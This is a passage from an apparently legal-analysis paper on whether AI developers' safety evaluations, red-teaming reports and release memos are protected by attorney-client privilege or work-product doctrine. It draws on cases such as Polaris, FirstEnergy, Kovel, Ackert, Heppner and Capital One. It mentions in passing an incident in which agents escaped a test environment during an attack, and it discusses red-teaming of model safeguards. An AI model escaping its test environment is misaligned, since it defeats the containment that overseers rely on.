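Much of the evidence against Polaris came from the report itself, which was titled "Embracing Safety as a Business Priority". It said that the firm did not represent Polaris over the recall or the commission's questions and that Polaris had hired it "to make the company better when it comes to dealing with safety concerns". The recommendations covered engineering, design and corporate practices, and managers and directors received them so that they could change how the company operated. Some passages interpreted the commission's regulations, but the special master had found that they could be separated from the rest.

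The majority upheld the special master's finding. It treated a document's main purpose as a question of fact, so it would overturn the finding only for clear error. The label on each page did not help Polaris, since under Minnesota precedent a label alone cannot make a document privileged. But McKeig stressed that the privilege still covers legal advice in a document whose main purpose is business, and sent the case back so the trial court could decide which passages to black out.

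The Minnesota Supreme Court did not decide whether the audit was work product. Polaris had argued in the lower courts that it was, but did not raise the point before the Supreme Court. Polaris had a decent argument that it expected a lawsuit, because its regulator had just warned it in writing about "reasonably anticipated litigation." It would have been harder to show that Polaris commissioned the audit because of that lawsuit, since the report described a different purpose.

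Justice Anderson dissented, joined by Chief Justice Gildea. He accepted the predominant-purpose test but thought McKeig had applied it badly. After learning that a regulator was investigating it, Polaris had hired the regulator's former general counsel, not an engineer or a business consultant. Under Minnesota precedent, courts presume that a client who takes a matter to a lawyer wants legal advice, and Anderson did not think Thompson had rebutted that presumption. He noted that the first 19 pages contained facts relevant to Polaris's legal exposure, including who at the company knew what, and when. He also doubted that anyone could separate the legal recommendations from the business ones, because they were the same recommendations. He thought the decision would lead lawyers to "pepper client communications with legalese and superfluous citations".

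Anderson has a point about context. The majority gave little weight to the audit's start within weeks of the commission's letter, and a company in trouble with its regulator usually wants to know how to avoid more trouble. But the law firm itself wrote that it did not represent Polaris over the recall or the investigation, and a court could hardly ignore that statement.

Suppose the developer in the example hires a former government lawyer to review its safety programme after a worrying test. The lawyer interviews engineers, finds that the release committee often receives scores too late to act on them, and recommends a new schedule and more staff. Under *Polaris*, the developer would probably have to produce those findings and recommendations, but could black out a section on whether the delays violated any law. Under *Kellogg*, it might protect the whole review by proving that legal compliance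 was a significant reason for it.

### FirstEnergy and the criminal charges

A lower court ruled against FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, in a privilege dispute because the company had used its lawyers' findings to make business decisions. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed the ruling.

In July 2020 federal prosecutors charged Larry Householder, speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives, with a racketeering offence. They alleged that a company, which readers understood to be FirstEnergy, had contributed millions of dollars to politicians' campaign funds to secure a law that included a $1.3 billion bailout. FirstEnergy received subpoenas, and its share price fell by 45% the day after the charges became public. Within a week, the company had hired one law firm, Jones Day, and an independent board committee had hired another, Squire Patton Boggs,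 to investigate. Shareholders who sued FirstEnergy wanted everything the two firms had found. The district judge ordered FirstEnergy to produce it, reasoning that because the company had used the findings for business decisions, it must have wanted business advice.

The Sixth Circuit threw out that order in *In re FirstEnergy Corp* on 3 October 2025. The judges held that attorney-client privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice". Companies ask lawyers about pay plans, sales and dismissals, and then make business decisions based on the answers. If that removed the privilege, little legal advice to a company would be protected. The evidence also showed that FirstEnergy wanted legal advice from the start. Jones Day's job was to investigate and advise on the response to the criminal investigation, and the Squire lawyers met frequently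 with directors to discuss possible criminal and civil liability.

The shareholders argued that the two firms had merely reported facts. The judges agreed that a lawyer cannot make a fact privileged by telling it to a client, but they also wrote, "There is no such thing as legal advice without facts." The firms had gone beyond reporting facts and assessed whether FirstEnergy's conduct was lawful and what consequences might follow.

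The judges also held that the investigation materials were work product under the "because of" test. FirstEnergy had very strong evidence that it expected litigation. It faced subpoenas when the internal investigations began, and within weeks it or its directors and officers also faced eight civil suits and several government investigations. Even the shareholders had conceded that there would "obviously" have been no internal investigations without the Department of Justice's. The full court declined to rehear the case in November 2025, and no judge asked for a vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025).

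In its final opinion, the Sixth Circuit wrote that FirstEnergy "primarily" sought and received legal advice, which is the language of the primary-purpose test. The evidence was so one-sided that the judges did not have to explain how they would treat a record that was half legal and half business. Law360's *Utilizing 6th Circ.'s Expanded Internal Investigation Protection* (2025) gave a broader reading, but it was discussing an earlier order that had put the district judge's ruling on hold. The article took that order to mean that going to a lawyer for any reason is enough, which "all but dismisses" the question of why a company wanted the materials.

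A developer might still cite the ruling to protect the 62% score, arguing that the release committee's use of the score was only a later business use, like FirstEnergy's decisions after its investigations. But the committee's need for the score was a reason for running the test. Engineers would have tested the model even if nobody had threatened to sue, as they had presumably tested earlier ones. FirstEnergy, by contrast, would not have investigated without the criminal case, by the shareholders' own account.

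This makes some of the practical advice about *FirstEnergy* less useful for routine testing. *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, by Heller, Ongun and colleagues, recommends that companies document any expected litigation as part of their reasons for starting an investigation. That is sensible after an incident, but a memo saying that a developer expects lawsuits over biological weapons would do much less to protect a test it runs on every model. The plaintiff could point out that the company ran the same test before anyone wrote the memo.

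OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack could involve both legal and business work. If outside lawyers investigated to advise OpenAI on the states' subpoenas, their files would be much like FirstEnergy's. Engineers would have had to find out how the agents escaped and fix the test environment even without the subpoenas, so records of that work would be much harder to protect.

### Whether regulation turns safety work into legal work

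A company in a heavily regulated industry may argue that almost everything it does about safety is a legal matter. Polaris made this argument about vehicles, citing the observation in *Upjohn* that companies constantly consult lawyers about how to obey complicated regulations.

Anderson's dissent argues more specifically that a lawyer advising a company on possible Consumer Product Safety Commission penalties would need to know about its testing and even its workplace culture. This is because the Commission, when setting a penalty, may consider whether the company had an effective system for collecting safety information and whether it adequately tested the product before sale. An AI developer could make the same argument about any law that makes its precautions relevant to its liability.

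Drug companies are at least as heavily regulated as vehicle makers, and courts have not accepted the argument from them. Thousands of people sued AstraZeneca over its antipsychotic drug Seroquel, and plaintiffs alleged that it had failed to warn of side effects, including a risk of diabetes, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Drug Collections*. In a 2008 order in that litigation, which McKeig quotes, a federal court in Florida held that extensive regulation "does not make the everyday business activities legally privileged from discovery". McKeig also cites a 2015 ruling in a case against the drug company AbbVie, in which the court observed that heavily regulated companies consider regulation in nearly all their business decisions. If that were enough for privilege, nearly all of these companies' business records would be privileged.

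The litigation over Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how a court can sort such records one at a time. Merck claimed privilege over many documents, and Fallon (2007), in *In Re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*, reviewed a special master's recommendations on a representative sample. One email thread from April 2002 included a request for legal advice about an article. According to the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Special Master Recommended Ruling* (2007), the thread's first message was not primarily for legal advice because the sender had asked many people to review it. The special master also rejected Merck's claim to the whole of another document, an attachment to a dual-purpose message, but let Merck black out a lawyer's comment.

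Merck also could not protect a record merely because the company had followed a lawyer's advice. The Eastern District of Louisiana's *Court's Rulings on Merck's Objections to the Special Master's Recommendations* (2007) reject one such claim because the document did not reveal what the advice was. Companies are presumed to follow their lawyers' advice, so on Merck's reasoning "everything becomes privileged". If an AI developer's lawyers recommended a testing programme, their recommendation could be privileged, but a test score would not become privileged just because the company had followed their advice.

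According to a passage from the Vioxx litigation that Anderson quotes in his *Polaris* dissent, the privilege concerns advice about laws that society imposes, not "the rules that we impose on ourselves through guidelines, manuals, or otherwise". This is particularly awkward for AI developers. The developer's 50% limit is self-imposed, so a memo about whether 62% exceeds it is not legal advice merely because a lawyer wrote it. If the lawyer also considered whether ignoring the limit would make the company's public promises misleading, that part would be legal advice, because laws against deceiving consumers or investors come from outside the company.

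Regulation does not always count against privilege either. KBR's investigation was privileged even though federal rules required it, and Kavanaugh warned that the opposite rule would strip protection from investigations at many companies that must have compliance programmes. This is in some tension with the AbbVie ruling that the privilege does not cover regulatory advice sought for a business purpose. FirstEnergy's success makes the AbbVie rule look rather strict, since nearly all regulatory advice eventually serves a business purpose. A judge could reconcile the rulings by asking whether the client needed a lawyer to interpret or apply the law, or just someone to run the regulated activity. Most dangerous-capability evaluations require a biologist or a security engineer rather than a lawyer.

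### How the example comes out under each test

The evaluator's original report on the 62% score should fail either version of the test. Under *Kellogg*, the developer could argue that sending a copy to the lawyer shows a significant legal purpose, but it would need better evidence than the lawyer's name on the address line, such as a sworn statement that the lawyer had asked for the report to answer a particular legal question. Even then, the protection might cover only the lawyer's copy.

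The result is more likely to change for the release memo. Suppose the head of safety and the general counsel write it together. In half of it, they analyse whether releasing the model at 62% would break the law or contradict the company's public statements. In the other half, they compare two safeguards, one of which would have cost more and delayed the release by a month. Both later swear, truthfully, that the two halves mattered equally.

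Under a strict primary-purpose test, the developer could not withhold the whole memo, because it must prove that legal advice was the main purpose and can show only that the legal and business purposes were equally important. It could black out the legal half but would have to hand over the comparison of safeguards. Under *Kellogg*, it could withhold both halves, because legal advice was plainly a significant purpose of the memo. That would make it harder for a plaintiff to prove that the developer knew about a better safeguard and rejected it to save time. The plaintiff could still ask witnesses what safeguards the company had considered, but could not check their answers against the memo.

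*FirstEnergy* would support the developer's claim of privilege over the memo only if the memo's main purpose was legal advice. In that case, the release committee could use the advice to decide on the release without destroying the privilege. The ruling does not address memos whose legal and business purposes are equally important.

| Record | Primary-purpose test | *Kellogg* test |
|---|---|---|
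| Report on the 62% score, sent to engineers, executives and a lawyer | Not privileged | Probably not privileged |
| Release memo, half legal advice and half comparison of safeguards | Developer blacks out the legal half and produces the rest | Whole memo privileged |
| Law firm's general review of safety practices | Probably produced with the legal passages blacked out, as in *Polaris* | Probably privileged if legal compliance was a significant aim |
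| Lawyers' investigation after a subpoena | Privileged, and probably work product too | Privileged, and probably work product too |

Evidence of purpose can matter more than which legal test the court applies. Workday kept its bias tests privileged in a court within the Ninth Circuit by showing that their overall purpose was legal advice. Polaris lost even though it had used a prominent law firm and put a privilege label on every page, partly because its lawyers had described their work as something other than legal advice. Appeals courts also tend to defer to the first judge's view of a document's purpose, so a developer that makes a weak case at the start may not be able to fix it later.

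A developer can't count on being sued where the more generous test applies, either. The Ninth Circuit said in its ruling that no other federal appeals court had openly adopted *Kellogg*, although some district judges had. State privilege law is no more promising. McKeig found that the overwhelming majority of state courts to adopt a test had chosen predominant purpose, including a California appeals court in 1989. California has its own case law on how to apply that test, but *Kellogg* would still be a poor case to rely on in the state's suit against OpenAI. A developer that wants to keep a lawyer's analysis confidential would do better to put it in a separate memo and send the engineers' comparison of safeguards to the release committee as an ordinary business record.

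## Outside evaluators and AI tools working for lawyers

*Upjohn* lets a company's lawyers talk confidentially with its employees, but developers also use outside testers. Sharing a privileged communication with them would normally waive the privilege, but courts make an exception for an expert whose help a lawyer needs to give legal advice. Lawyers call such an expert a Kovel agent, after an accountant who refused to answer a grand jury's questions.

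### The accountant as interpreter

Kovel, a former federal tax agent, had worked since 1943 for a law firm that specialised in tax. In September 1961 a grand jury was investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, and wanted to know why he had sent Kovel a statement of his assets and liabilities. Kovel claimed privilege. The trial judge thought the privilege never extended beyond lawyers, and sentenced Kovel to a year in prison for contempt.

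In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), Judge Friendly held that privilege can cover what a client tells a lawyer's accountant if the accountant's presence is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the client's consultation with the lawyer. He rejected both Kovel's argument that everything a client tells a law firm's employee is privileged and the government's argument that nothing a client tells an accountant can be. He compared the accountant to an interpreter, since accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. A lawyer whose client speaks only a foreign language could have someone who knows the language interview the client and report back with a summary, without destroying the privilege.

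The client must still speak in confidence and want the lawyer's legal advice. There is no privilege if the client wants only accounting work or the accountant's own advice. Friendly also warned that lawyers cannot create a privilege by putting "accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls" who are "operating under their own steam". He admitted that his line might look arbitrary, since a client who talks to his own accountant first and a lawyer later gets no protection for the first conversation. The court sent the case back because nobody had established why Hopps was communicating with Kovel instead of with his lawyer.

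Some AI testers do much the same job as Kovel's accountant. If engineers give a lawyer 300 transcripts from a biological-weapons test, the lawyer probably can't tell which answers would help an attacker and which only repeat textbook material. A biologist who reads the transcripts and explains the difference is interpreting the client's information.

### When the expert supplies new information

Most evaluators do more than explain existing transcripts, and a later decision by the same appeals court makes privilege harder to claim for that additional work. In 1989 David Ackert, an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, pitched Paramount an investment that was supposed to reduce the company's taxes. Paramount's tax counsel, Eugene Meyers, met him several more times to learn how the deal would work. Seven years later the IRS wanted to question Ackert, and Paramount claimed privilege over his conversations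 with Meyers.

In *United States v. Ackert* (1999), Judge Leval assumed that Meyers had wanted the information to advise Paramount and that it had helped him significantly, but still rejected the privilege claim. The privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer, "not communications that prove important to an attorney's legal advice". Meyers had gone to Ackert for facts that Paramount did not have, rather than to have him translate what Paramount had said.

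Developers usually hire outside testers to learn facts they don't already have. If a red-teaming firm runs a new test and tells the developer's lawyer that the model scored 62%, it is supplying a fact that neither the lawyer nor the developer knew.

The developer could reply that Ackert was trying to sell Paramount something and had not been hired to help its lawyer, whereas the red-teaming firm works for the lawyer and examines the client's own model. Friendly's interpreter could also draw on his own knowledge when summarising the client's story. Some judges have extended the privilege well beyond translation. Kaplan (2003), in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas Dated March 24, 2003*, applied it to public relations consultants whom defence lawyers had hired to help them handle a client's legal problems. But a model's answers to new questions are not something the client has told anyone, so a judge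 who follows *Ackert* closely would be more likely to protect the firm's explanation of old transcripts than the results of new tests.

Workday kept its bias-test results privileged despite the *Ackert* objection, partly because its lawyers had guided the work closely. Oddly, if the same lawyers had hired an outside firm to run the same tests, the plaintiffs could have argued that the firm was supplying information rather than interpreting it.

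### Contractors who function as employees

A developer can avoid the interpreter question if the outsider is effectively an employee. In *In re Bieter Co.* (1994), an independent consultant had worked closely with a partnership on a property development and dealt with its lawyers on its behalf. A federal appeals court treated him as the functional equivalent of an employee, so the reasoning of *Upjohn* applied to him. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same approach in *United States v. Graf* (2010).

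Suppose a contractor has worked on the developer's evaluation team for two years, has a company account and attends team meetings. The company's lawyers could probably question that contractor about a test as confidentially as they could question an employee. But this would not protect the report on the 62% score if the contractor had written it, because an employee's routine report isn't privileged either. A firm that tests the model for three weeks and then moves on to a competitor's model would struggle to qualify for the same treatment as an employee.

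California's state courts apply their own statute, which allows a client to share a communication with people to whom disclosure is "reasonably necessary" for consulting the lawyer. The federal cases would therefore be persuasive authority at most in the state's suit against OpenAI.

### A red-teaming firm hired by outside counsel

After the attack in the example, the developer's outside lawyers might hire a red-teaming firm to find out whether the attacker could have got past stronger safeguards. Eichen and colleagues think such a firm's work could be privileged if its help is necessary to translate technical concepts for the lawyer. They recommend that:

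- outside counsel hires the firm, and a lawyer directs its work
- the engagement letter describes the work as assistance with legal advice
- the lawyers record how they relied on the findings
- the developer uses a different firm for its business testing

The last point matters because it will be hard to show that this job was different if the firm already tests the developer's models every quarter. Capital One had a similar problem when it claimed work-product protection for a security firm's report on a data breach.

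An engagement letter is useful evidence, but a judge will also look at what the outside firm did. If the lawyers choose the attacks, receive the only report and use it to advise on liability, the arrangement meets most of *Kovel*'s conditions. If the firm runs its standard set of attacks and sends the developer's engineers a list of fixes, the developer is buying a security service, even though a lawyer's name is on the contract. *Ackert* remains a risk even in the first arrangement, so the developer would probably claim work-product protection as well.

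### Independent groups that publish

METR is a nonprofit research group that tests advanced models and publishes reports on them. Suppose it tests the developer's model before release and plans to publish its findings. It decides what to measure and how to interpret the results, and it writes for the public and other researchers. METR is operating under its "own steam," in Friendly's phrase, and anyone who consults it wants its opinion rather than a lawyer's.

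The developer could ask METR to sign a confidentiality agreement covering trade secrets or dangerous details. The agreement might keep that material out of the published report, but it would not create attorney-client privilege. A plaintiff could still subpoena METR, and the developer would have to ask the judge to limit who could see its secrets.

Hiring METR through a law firm would not solve this, because a lawyer's agent and an independent evaluator have incompatible duties. The agent works on the lawyer's questions and keeps the answers confidential, and the client decides whether anyone else learns them. An independent evaluator is useful to outsiders because the developer can't suppress a bad result. If METR could publish over the lawyer's objection, the developer would have trouble proving that it expected confidentiality. If the lawyer could stop publication, readers would have good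 reason to discount any favourable report, since the lawyer could withhold unfavourable ones.

The developer could let METR run its public evaluation and then have a separate biologist, working only for the lawyers, explain what the results mean for the company's liability. The biologist's private explanation might be privileged, but METR's scores would not be. Similarly, OpenAI could hardly call the independent report it published after the Hugging Face attack a confidential communication with its lawyers, though it might claim protection for the lawyers' own analysis of the report.

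### Government institutes

A government institute is even less likely to qualify. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models in cooperation with developers. Their staff work for a government, which may use the results to make policy or pass them to other agencies. They do not take instructions from the developer's lawyers or help those lawyers advise the company.

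Confidentiality is also a problem. In a footnote to *Kovel*, Friendly discussed an earlier tax case in which, on one reading of the record, the client had given information to an accountant to pass on to a federal tax agent. If so, he wrote, "the necessary element of confidentiality was lacking". A report that a developer's engineers write for an institute seems to lack confidentiality for the same reason, even if a lawyer edits it first. The lawyer's private advice about what to tell the institute could still be privileged.

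The government may have its own protections. For example, a US agency can sometimes refuse a public-records request for a company's confidential commercial information. But that rule governs what the agency releases to the public and does not give the developer a privilege in a lawsuit.

| Condition | Red-teaming firm hired by outside counsel | METR, publishing its findings | Government institute |
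|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer directs the work | Yes, if the lawyer really chooses what to test | No | No |
| The work helps the lawyer understand the client's information | Yes for explaining transcripts; doubtful for new test results | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |
| The findings stay confidential | Yes, if only the legal team receives them | No for published findings; a contract may restrict the rest | No, the government has them |
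| The evaluator functions as an employee | Only if deeply embedded in the company | No | No |

### United States v. Heppner

Software already does much of the work in a safety evaluation, so a developer might argue that an AI system testing a model for a lawyer is also a Kovel agent. A criminal case about a man who used a chatbot to prepare his defence gives this argument some support.

In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner, an executive, on charges of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Before the indictment, when he already had lawyers and knew he was a target, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. He included information from his lawyers and later gave them the reports. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they arrested him.

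In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents Heppner had created with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose it to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and sending them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged. The work-product claim failed because he had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

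Rakoff found the question of purpose closer than the others. He wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said" to have worked like "a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent", and he cited *Kovel*. This remark is not binding because the decision did not depend on it, and its wording is tentative.

Law firms have nevertheless based advice on it. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) recommends business versions of AI tools that do not train on users' data, and suggests that a client working for a lawyer state this in the prompt. Stating this is sensible for legal research, but in a safety evaluation the model might answer differently if the prompt mentions a lawsuit. An engineer running the evaluation could instead keep the lawyer's instruction in a separate file.

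### AI systems that run evaluations

Suppose an AI agent, instead of engineers, replays 40 of the attacker's conversations for the lawyer, and a second model grades the answers and writes the lawyer a summary. If the developer runs everything on its own computers, it avoids the confidentiality problem that Heppner had with Anthropic's policy. The work also fits Rakoff's remark, since the lawyer directed it and wanted it for legal advice. *Ackert* would still be an obstacle because the replay produces new facts about the safeguards, even if the summary arguably interprets the transcripts for the lawyer.

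Rakoff's reasoning also contains some tension. He wrote that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which a user cannot have with Claude. It is not obvious how something incapable of that relationship could become a lawyer's agent. Perhaps the relationship that matters is between client and lawyer, and the software only helps the lawyer understand the client.

A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a magistrate judge in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman suing her employer without a lawyer had not waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT to prepare her case, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, argue that Rakoff should similarly have treated Claude like online word-processing software. Langan, Herrera and Nugent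 (2026) answer in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that a word processor does not learn from its users' documents. When a provider trains on users' prompts, a later model might repeat a distinctive passage to someone else, as researchers have shown can happen with other training data.

That answer is weaker when a developer tests its own model privately, unless it then trains on the transcripts. If it does, the leak matters much less than the evidence that the training team was using the lawyer's test.

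If a grading model is only a tool, the developer doesn't need *Kovel*. A judge would look at who ran the software and why, as with Workday's bias tests and OpenAI's spreadsheet. This seems a better way to analyse in-house evaluations than asking whether a program resembles the accountant in *Kovel*, and it would leave most of those evaluations unprotected.

### Later rulings on AI tools and prompts

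The law firm Jones Walker points out that neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* involved a client using a confidential business AI tool on their lawyer's instructions. Several later rulings address related questions. Langan and colleagues report that in March 2026 a federal court in Colorado followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X*, holding that a man without a lawyer did not automatically lose work-product protection by using AI, though he had to name the tool.

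A Kansas ruling suggests that outside evaluators should be careful about giving AI tools access to confidential files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against Airbnb, gave an AI workspace access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman said he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his hard drive. On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the program access still counted as submitting the files to it, which the protective order allowed only after he had certified certain safeguards. Tillman admitted that he could not prove what the provider had kept. The ruling was not about privilege, but a red-teaming firm that lets another company's AI agent read a lawyer's files could face a similar argument about confidentiality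 and might have the same problem of proof.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California protected prompts that authors' lawyers had written to test what ChatGPT knew about their clients' books. The court treated the prompts as the lawyers' opinion work product, and the National Law Review considers the ruling foundational. A safety test that a developer's lawyers wrote themselves for a lawsuit would closely resemble those prompts.

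Different rules apply if an expert testifies. An environmental group suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut hired the historian Naomi Oreskes, whose team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out documents for her to review. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the team's prompts, apparently the first federal order of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. He reasoned that prompts used to select an expert's documents are part of "the basis" for her opinions, which her report must disclose under Rule 26, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The group had said it kept no experimental prompts.

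If the developer in the example called its red-teaming expert to testify that the safeguards worked, the plaintiff could cite this ruling to demand the attack prompts and the grading model's instructions. A developer that wants both confidential advice and testimony would be safer using two experts, because if one expert did both, the parties could dispute which prompts were for the advice and which were for the testimony.

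## When testing counts as preparation for litigation

A red-teaming firm that finds new facts for a lawyer may fall outside attorney-client privilege, as the investment banker in *Ackert* did. Work-product protection avoids that problem, because it covers what a party's lawyers and consultants find out for themselves. But the developer must show that the test records were made because of litigation, and a company that tests every model before release would have made most of them anyway.

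### The sunken tug

In February 1943 the tug *J. M. Taylor* sank in the Delaware River, and five of its nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners and their insurers hired a law firm to handle the claims they expected. One of its lawyers, Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors and made notes of what other witnesses told him. Hickman, the administrator of a dead crewman's estate, sued and demanded copies of the written statements and a detailed account of the oral ones. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused, and the trial court ordered them jailed for contempt until they complied.

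In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Murphy agreed that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because it does not cover what a lawyer learns from witnesses, but he refused to let Hickman have the lawyer's papers on demand. He reasoned that lawyers need some privacy to prepare a case, and that if opponents could get their files by asking, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

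Hickman lost partly because he did not need the papers. The survivors had testified at a public hearing, he could interview them himself, and the owners had answered his other questions. Murphy accepted that a court might order a lawyer to produce written statements if they contained facts essential to the other side's case, or if the witnesses were no longer available. But he did not think Hickman could make any showing that would justify forcing Fortenbaugh to disclose his notes and memories of conversations.

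Rule 26(b)(3), adopted in 1970, keeps this distinction between fact and opinion work product. Transcripts and scores from an AI test would usually be fact work product, which an opponent can get by showing substantial need. A lawyer's note about which transcripts would alarm a jury would be opinion work product.

*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) criticises the *Heppner* ruling for overlooking that a party can create work product without a lawyer. The paper notes an exception in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which has held that a client's own materials cannot be work product. A developer sued there would have trouble protecting an engineer's report, even one written for a lawsuit. Elsewhere, that report could qualify as work product unless the lawsuit was only a speculative possibility when the engineer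 wrote it.

### How close the link to litigation must be

The "because of" test is the most generous of the common tests. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, adopted it in *United States v. Adlman* (1998), a case about an accounting firm's memo predicting how the IRS would attack a proposed corporate reorganisation in court. The company wanted the memo to help it decide whether to go ahead, and there could be no dispute with the IRS until it did. The court held that such a memo could still be work product if the company had commissioned it because of the expected litigation. It excluded records that the company would have created in essentially similar form even without the prospect of litigation.

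The Ninth Circuit applied the same test in a 2004 case known as *Torf*, after an environmental consultant. A lawyer hired Torf because the government was investigating a client's handling of hazardous waste. The client also needed some of Torf's work to meet its obligations to the Environmental Protection Agency. The court protected the documents because it could not separate the two purposes.

The Fifth Circuit protects a record only if its primary motivating purpose was to help with litigation. The memo in *Adlman* would probably fail that test, because its main purpose was to inform a business decision. The Fourth Circuit asks whether litigation was the "driving force" behind a record, and expects the party to face an actual claim, or a potential claim following an actual event.

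These differences could matter for the release memo described earlier, half of which is legal analysis. If that half predicts how the families of an attack's victims might sue, the developer could compare it to the memo in *Adlman*. The developer would have a harder time in the Fourth Circuit, because no attack has happened yet. The choice of legal test hardly matters for the 62% score, because the developer would have produced the score anyway.

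California's state courts, where OpenAI faces the attorney general's suit, use a different rule. The state's statute protects a lawyer's work product even if the lawyer did not expect litigation. It could protect a lawyer's memo about a planned release, but it would do little to protect a report that engineers wrote on their own.

### Capital One's two contracts

In 2015 Capital One, a US bank, signed an agreement with the security firm Mandiant so that the bank could respond quickly to a data breach. Under a statement of work from January 2019, Mandiant would provide incident response, forensic analysis and help with repairs, and write a final report. That July the bank confirmed a breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement for the same services on the same payment terms. The main change was that Mandiant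 would now take directions from Debevoise and send it the report first.

Customers who sued the bank asked for the report, and a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that order in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020). He applied a two-part version of the Fourth Circuit's test:

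- Litigation was a real likelihood, and not merely a possibility, when someone created the record.
- Nobody would have created the record in essentially the same form without the litigation.

Nobody disputed that the first part was met, since a bank that loses its customers' data can expect lawsuits. Capital One argued that this should be enough to protect a record created after the threat of litigation arises. Trenga disagreed. A company may have to investigate an incident for its own reasons even when it expects to be sued.

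On the second part, the bank said that Mandiant would have focused on repairs if it had worked for the business. Trenga found this argument "hollow" because the two agreements covered identical services. The bank also argued that it had met its business needs separately, through a short internal report by its cybersecurity staff. But nothing in the evidence suggested that Mandiant would have written a report like the internal one without Debevoise. The bank had the burden of proof, and its only significant evidence was that lawyers had directed the work and received the report first.

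Capital One's payments to Mandiant also weakened its claim. The bank first paid from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal expenses. It also sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Trenga thought the magistrate judge could use this circulation as evidence of why the bank had wanted the report, though he did not treat it as a waiver.

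Capital One complained that companies would now have to either stop keeping a security firm on retainer or hire an unfamiliar one after every breach. Trenga answered that companies could also give the same firm a different scope of work or use a different team. This answer is reasonable for breaches, which most companies hope will be rare, but it is less useful to an AI developer whose evaluation team runs the same tests every few weeks and is often the only group that knows how to run them.

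### Routine safety reviews

Developers may test models partly to avoid being sued, but that does not mean all their safety evaluations are done in anticipation of litigation. Nearly every safety precaution reduces the risk of a lawsuit. If that were enough, the records of a factory's fire drills would also be work product.

The Ninth Circuit considered a similar argument in a case about a cruise ship. Kevin Dowling, first mate of the *S.S. Independence*, injured his back in 1988 when he fell on the deck. He said he had slipped on oil leaking from mooring equipment, and he asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee from the year before his fall. The company claimed a different protection, the "self-critical analysis" privilege, which some courts had recognised to encourage organisations to examine their own failings candidly. The trial court let the company withhold most of the minutes,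 and a jury found that it had not been negligent.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), Judge Hall held that no such privilege covers voluntary routine safety reviews, even if it exists for other material. She ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. She doubted that companies would stop reviewing safety because an opponent might read the results, since they want to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. Car makers, for example, kept running safety tests after an internal memo about costs and safety exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. She also thought the minutes could be invaluable to Dowling because they might show what the company knew about the leak, whether it considered it dangerous and whether it told anyone to fix it.

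The same reasoning applies to the 62% score. A plaintiff would want it to learn what the developer knew and what it did next, and a developer has good commercial reasons to test its models even if the results might come out in court. *Dowling* does not settle the work-product question, because the company never claimed work-product protection. But Hall's view that companies review safety for their own reasons would support a finding that they would have created the records even without litigation.

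Hall thought people were more likely to hold back when explaining a past accident than when routinely checking for hazards, because routine checks are meant to prevent lawsuits. She did not create a privilege for accident investigations, so a developer would still need to rely on work-product protection or attorney-client privilege for those.

### The consultant's report on Bard's filters

C. R. Bard, a medical device company, made the Recovery filter, which doctors put in a large vein to catch blood clots. In early 2004 Bard learned that two patients had died after their filters moved. Lawyers and patients sent letters demanding compensation, and in July Bard told its insurer to expect claims. In November its legal department hired a consultant, Dr John Lehmann, to assess the filter's risks. He compared reports of fractures, movement and deaths for the Recovery and seven other filters, reviewed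 laboratory tests, and concluded that the problems urgently needed further investigation.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona held in *In re Bard IVC Filters Products Liability Litigation* (2016) that Lehmann's report was work product under the "because of" test. Patients who later sued had some good arguments for being allowed to use it. Lehmann had been Bard's acting medical director until that May and had written reports on two filter problems in that job. Bard's staff had also used his new findings in internal safety documents.

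| | Capital One's breach report | Bard's filter report |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator's earlier role | Firm on retainer to respond to breaches | Acting medical director until six months earlier |
| The assignment from the lawyers | The same services as before | A broader comparison than Bard normally made |
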